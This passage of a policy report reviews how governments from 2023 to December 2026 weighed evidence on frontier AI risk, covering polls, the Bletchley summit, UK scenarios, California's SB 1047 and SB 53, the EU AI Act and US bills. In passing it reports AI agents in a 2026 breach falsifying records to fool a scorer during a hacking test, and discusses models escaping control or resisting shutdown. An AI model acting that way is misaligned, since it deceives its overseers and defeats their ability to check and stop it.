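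A third kind of question measures concern about AI alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. In it, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can sincerely hold these views and still vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol. The poll also found that few Americans thought either main party was better at handling AI. If voters see no difference between the parties on AI, neither party gains much by preparing for its risks.

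The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which are mostly a different issue. People can see a data centre, and critics say that it raises electricity bills and brings too few jobs to justify the tax breaks. Residents can check these claims against their own bills or a neighbouring town's experience, so the harms are present ones, or predictions based on them. Nobody can observe a future loss of control in this way. Opposition to data centres was already strong in the spring, before the attack on Hugging Face. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed.

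Some voters may use data centres to express wider fears. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes them as a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future, including resentment of technology billionaires. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI, as well as rising energy prices. An exit poll with one combined question cannot show how many of the 56% were thinking about jobs, bills or human extinction. Pollsters could find out by asking about each separately.

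Concerns about how data centres affect residents and concerns about dangerous AI capabilities call for different policies. A moratorium on data centres in one county protects its residents from higher bills, but a developer can train the same model elsewhere. Even a national moratorium would slow the growth of computing power without requiring anyone to test a model or report an incident. A legislator who blocks a data centre has a result to show voters before the next election, while one who funds inspectors to look for dangerous capabilities has nothing comparable and may never have, because if the inspectors do their job well the harm may not happen.

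## How governments have handled AI risks they could not yet observe

Some governments have funded inspectors to check AI models for risks they could not yet observe. Britain launched an institute to test frontier models in November 2023, when no model had caused a catastrophe and the attack on Hugging Face was more than two years away. Other governments have since had to decide how much evidence to require before acting on a risk nobody has seen, and how much attention to keep for people AI is already harming.

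### The Bletchley summit and Britain's scenarios

Britain launched the institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. They were concerned partly because poor understanding of the models made the risks hard to predict, and they did not ask for evidence that such harm was likely.

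Governments could easily accept this weak form of precaution because the declaration was not binding. They promised to study the risks together, develop tests and act "as appropriate". They also said that bias, loss of privacy and other present harms needed urgent attention, but they left these to existing international efforts and limited the work programme at the end of the declaration to frontier AI.

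British officials preparing for the summit had little to measure. In a 2023 evidence paper, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, noted that there were no agreed measures of a model's dangerous characteristics. It wrote scenarios instead of a forecast, and published them later in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025). The work had four steps:

1. Choose five major uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate.
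2. Give each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
3. Remove combinations that do not make sense. This left 13.
4. Ask experts to vote for the five most varied and informative ones.

In the scenario "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than many people expected and investors lose interest. In another, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", one system may have become so general that nobody can test it for every use. A government can consider how a policy would work in each scenario. For example, sending inspectors to three large developers might work if those companies controlled all the advanced models, but would fail if thousands of people ran capable models of their own.

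The office deliberately left out largely benign futures and assumed that the British government would do nothing new. That is reasonable for testing policies, but it means the scenarios cannot be used to judge whether AI is likely to turn out badly. The office also looked for steps that would help in every scenario, and the first one it listed addressed a present harm, bias in frontier models.

A new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), published in June 2026, concludes that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". In its most extreme scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, while developers neglect safety to stay ahead of one another. The office again gave no likelihoods, arguing that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty, though a larger laboratory trial or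 a better-defended cyber range would resolve some of it. Officials can still see that a policy fails in three scenarios out of five without knowing how likely each scenario is. The document is explicitly not a statement of policy, so no minister had to respond to the warning.

### From Safety to Security

France named the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and gave more attention to investment, jobs and public services than earlier summits had. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text was vague about global governance and did too little to address national security.

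The change was mostly political, and included a new US administration that saw regulation as a threat to American leadership in AI. The evidence of danger had not weakened. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published weeks earlier, described more capable models than the ones governments had worried about at Bletchley.

Days after the summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) wrote that his announcement echoed recent calls not to be too averse to risk, but the change does not look like a simple retreat from long-term risks. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would keep working on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would gain a criminal misuse team to study present harms such as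 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

In a letter to the chair of parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He said the government should prepare for tomorrow's risks as well as today's, including the possibility that the models themselves, and not only people who misuse them, will be dangerous. He cited the growth in capabilities relevant to national security over the previous 18 months as a reason for concern. Kyle was therefore sorting harms by whether they threaten security, not by whether they have already happened, which favoured fraud victims over people whom a biased system turns down for a job.

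The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among the critics. The government replied that the agency's work would not change and had always been about security. If so, the announcement changed very little in practice for people worried about bias. But the programmes Kyle named, such as a competition to fund ways of reducing bias, cannot replace an agency that can test frontier models before release. The government's own scenario report, published two months later, still recommended measures to reduce bias in frontier models.

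### Monitoring open model weights

The US government had already faced the narrower question of whether to restrict the publication of model weights. President Biden asked for advice on it in his 2023 executive order on AI, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

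NTIA examined the marginal risk of open weights compared with closed models and older tools. It concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule out ever needing them. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds that officials would develop, and restrict access or take other measures if the evidence called for it. NTIA also considered harms that open models were already causing, including sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, but did not recommend restricting weights on those grounds either. It weighed the risks and harms against benefits such as competition and independent research.

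Monitoring lets the government decide later how to handle models that nobody has released yet. It does nothing about a model whose weights are already public, so the policy is safe only if warnings come before release. Tests of closed models can provide some of these warnings, because the best open models usually reach similar capabilities months later.

A monitoring policy also depends on somebody continuing to monitor. Biden's order had required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, six months after NTIA reported, which ended the requirement. Officials could still test models that companies offered them, but they had lost a compulsory source of information that a monitoring policy might have used.

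### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

California's legislature wanted to go further with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down any model they controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Several duties would have applied before training began (Digital Trends, *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). The bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable damage.

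Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave four main objections:

- The bill selected models by their cost and computing power. A smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security".
- It took no account of whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
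- It applied strict standards even to basic functions, as long as a large system performed them.
- It was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, complained in a published reply that Newsom was faulting it both for doing too little and for doing too much. He was partly right, since Newsom's first objection is a reason to cover more models and his third is a reason to ask less of the ones covered. Newsom could answer that both follow from wanting rules based on actual risk instead of size. But officials would then need a reliable way to measure a model's risk, and in 2024 they had none.

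The second objection fits present harms much better than the ones SB 1047 was meant to prevent. The harm a faulty model does depends heavily on whether a hospital or a lender relies on it. But a model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if its only official use is answering homework questions, and a model that escapes during testing may have no official use at all.

Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. An analysis of AI's trajectory is itself a kind of extrapolation, but he did not say what result would have satisfied him. The best-known measurement of such a trajectory, METR's time horizon, came out six months after the veto.

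He was more willing to regulate present harms, and said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. He also began his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave the state an economic reason to be careful about a law aimed at them.

### The expert report and SB 53

In the June 2025 report that Newsom had requested from experts, Bommasani and colleagues rejected the idea that a government has to see a harm before it can have evidence of it. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage. The comparison supports their point about evidence, but it makes predictions about AI look more reliable than they are, because physicists understood nuclear reactions far better than anyone understands how a model might escape control.

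They sorted risks by the strength of the evidence, following the first *International AI Safety Report*. There was clear evidence of scams, non-consensual sexual images, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The evidence for large job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control was unclear but growing. They nevertheless spent most of their report on frontier models, and left AI's effects on workers and the environmental effects of data centres to others.

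Much of the new evidence had appeared since the veto. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote that its next model would quite probably need stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and in May it added them. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test. Most of this evidence came from companies describing their own models, and none of it showed anyone being hurt. But it was evidence about how AI capabilities were developing, which Newsom had said he wanted.

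The law that followed was nevertheless weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed. He signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). An analysis for the California Legislature called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

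| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Not prohibited |
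| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 still uses computing power to decide which models it covers, the feature Newsom had listed first among his objections. Bommasani and colleagues had called such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and this one triggers only duties to publish and report. The legislature reduced the burden further by requiring only large developers to publish a framework, with a cut-off that CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives as $500 million in annual revenue. This protects start-ups but leaves a gap of the kind Newsom warned about, because a well-funded company with little revenue can train a very capable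 model.

The definition of a catastrophic risk in the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025) has several parts. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

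- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a risk must meet the test for size of harm and involve one of these three actions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the four criteria as if any one would be enough.

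California's "foreseeable and material" standard requires fairly little evidence. New York's RAISE Act, as first proposed, would have counted only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and few experts would call a catastrophe probable. But California also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which excludes harms that build up. The FBI recorded $893 million in AI-related fraud losses for 2025, and these would not count even if the total were ten times higher, because they came from thousands of separate crimes. California leaves such fraud to its other laws.

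The numbers were the result of bargaining. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people and would have required large developers to get outside audits from 2030, while an amended version lowered the threshold to 50. The final law kept the lower threshold and does not require audits.

SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in their own internal use of models, according to CalMatters's summary of the bill. This unusual requirement fits the events of 2026 well, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

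The rule on incidents fits less well. Developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents in July injured nobody. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. A lawyer could argue either way about whether developers must report agents that falsified records to fool a scorer during a hacking test. That case is the clearest warning so far, and a law meant to provide early warnings should make clear whether it has to be reported.

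### The European Union's threshold

The European Union had already adopted binding rules in 2024. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

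Legislators used computing power as a proxy for danger because they could not measure danger directly. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, but can only learn what the model is capable of afterwards, if the tests are good enough. Computing power is also easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A model with 200 billion weights trained on the same data uses 1.8 × 10²⁵ and falls under the rules, although this difference does not show that the second model is dangerous and the first is not.

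The proxy also becomes less accurate over time. If training methods become 2.5 times more efficient each year, as the 2024 *Science* paper estimated, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2024 by using 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 2026. Developers have also learned to improve answers by using more computing power after training, while the model works on a problem, and the threshold doesn't count that. The Act allows for some of these errors. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

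Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are stricter than California's, because a company that has described a risk accurately must still reduce it. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission received in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and examine four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most leading American developers signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

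The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, restrict a model or take it off the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, a negligible amount for a company that size.

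The Act gives present harms more space than catastrophic ones. It bans some practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and those bans have applied since February 2025. It also regulates high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. However, legislators scheduled the main duties for these uses to begin later than those for general-purpose models. As a result, companies had to assess the risk of losing control of a frontier model before they had to meet the Act's standards for hiring software. Part of the reason is that the few developers of general-purpose models could follow a code of practice, whereas the thousands of companies covered by the high-risk rules needed detailed technical standards that did not exist yet.

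### Washington after a resignation

Members of the US Congress introduced bills in response to the attack on Hugging Face, but without great urgency. The urgency came after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X on 8 September 2026 that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action within days. One Republican wanted a special session on AI.

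Coxon's warning described what he and his colleagues believed and contained no new measurement. They see models before the public does, but other specialists with similar access are less alarmed. The breach in July was better evidence because investigators could check what had happened. In *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times, a policy adviser says most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. That may explain why a resignation moved them more than a technical report did.

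A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them. Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profit groups. Coxon said the decision was his own.

President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. But industry leaders who ask for rules that would hurt them may be sincere, so his question can also support the opposite conclusion. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China, according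 to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Three of the bills before Congress would let the government act at very different points:

| Bill | What it would require | What would let the government stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Public safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports | The Secretary of Commerce finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
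| AI Kill Switch Act | A working way to shut the system down | The system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Nothing further: the pause would start under the law itself |

The AI Kill Switch Act requires the most evidence before officials can intervene. According to Crowell & Moring, officials could order a shutdown only after certain catastrophic incidents, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. The duty to build the switch in advance is more useful, provided the switch still works on a system trying to avoid shutdown.

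The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop all training of models above 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. A hostile administration could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving one post in the department vacant. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The European Union uses the same threshold only to decide who must test and report.

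The definition of superintelligence is also a problem. The Standard describes it as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring mention criteria such as speeding up AI research and getting into secured systems without permission. By late 2026 AI was arguably doing both. The ban might already cover existing models if meeting any one criterion were enough, but it might cover no models for years if a system had to meet all of them.

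The FRONTIER Act lies between the two, and was the only one of the three that would have seriously affected existing law. As introduced, it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, probably including much of SB 53. If the federal version proved weak, supporters of stronger rules could therefore have ended up with fewer of them.

### What had become law by December 2026

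None of these bills had. The administration preferred voluntary measures, and in late September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes its steps as largely voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A company can stop cooperating without breaking the law. Executive Order 14409, which The Standard also describes, includes some national security measures but rules out mandatory licensing of models before release.

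The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new members do not take their seats until January 2027, so the result changed no law in 2026. Even then, Democrats will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto by Trump.

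Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was already rewriting it to win votes. Her changes would make it override only state laws weaker than the federal one and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to them. On 4 December, AP reported no consensus in Congress on what a final bill should include or whether federal rules should replace state ones.

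Policy on data centres moved faster. In November, voters approved more than 40 local and state ballot measures restricting them, according to Crowell & Moring. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres.

The table sets out the main decisions and the position each had reached by early December 2026.

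| Decision | Evidence demanded | Type of rule | Treatment of present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | The possibility of catastrophe | None: shared research and testing | Called urgent, but left to existing efforts |
| UK scenarios, 2023 and 2026 | Plausible futures, without probabilities | None: a planning tool | Reducing bias recommended in the first edition |
| NTIA report on open weights, 2024 | Proof of marginal risk before any restriction | None: monitoring, with restrictions possible later | Considered, but not thought to justify restrictions |
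| EU AI Act, 2024 | Computing power above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | Binding duties to test, report and reduce risk | Some practices banned; high-risk uses regulated on a later schedule |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | An "empirical trajectory analysis" | None | More than a dozen separate bills signed |
| Renaming of the UK institute, 2025 | Growing capabilities relevant to security | None: government research and testing | Fraud and child abuse images included, bias left out |
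| SB 53, 2025 | A "foreseeable and material" risk | Binding process rules | Left to other state laws |
| White House accord, 2026 | None specified | Voluntary audits | Not the main subject |
| Congress, to December 2026 | No agreement | No law on frontier models | A bill on data centres and energy advanced in the Senate |
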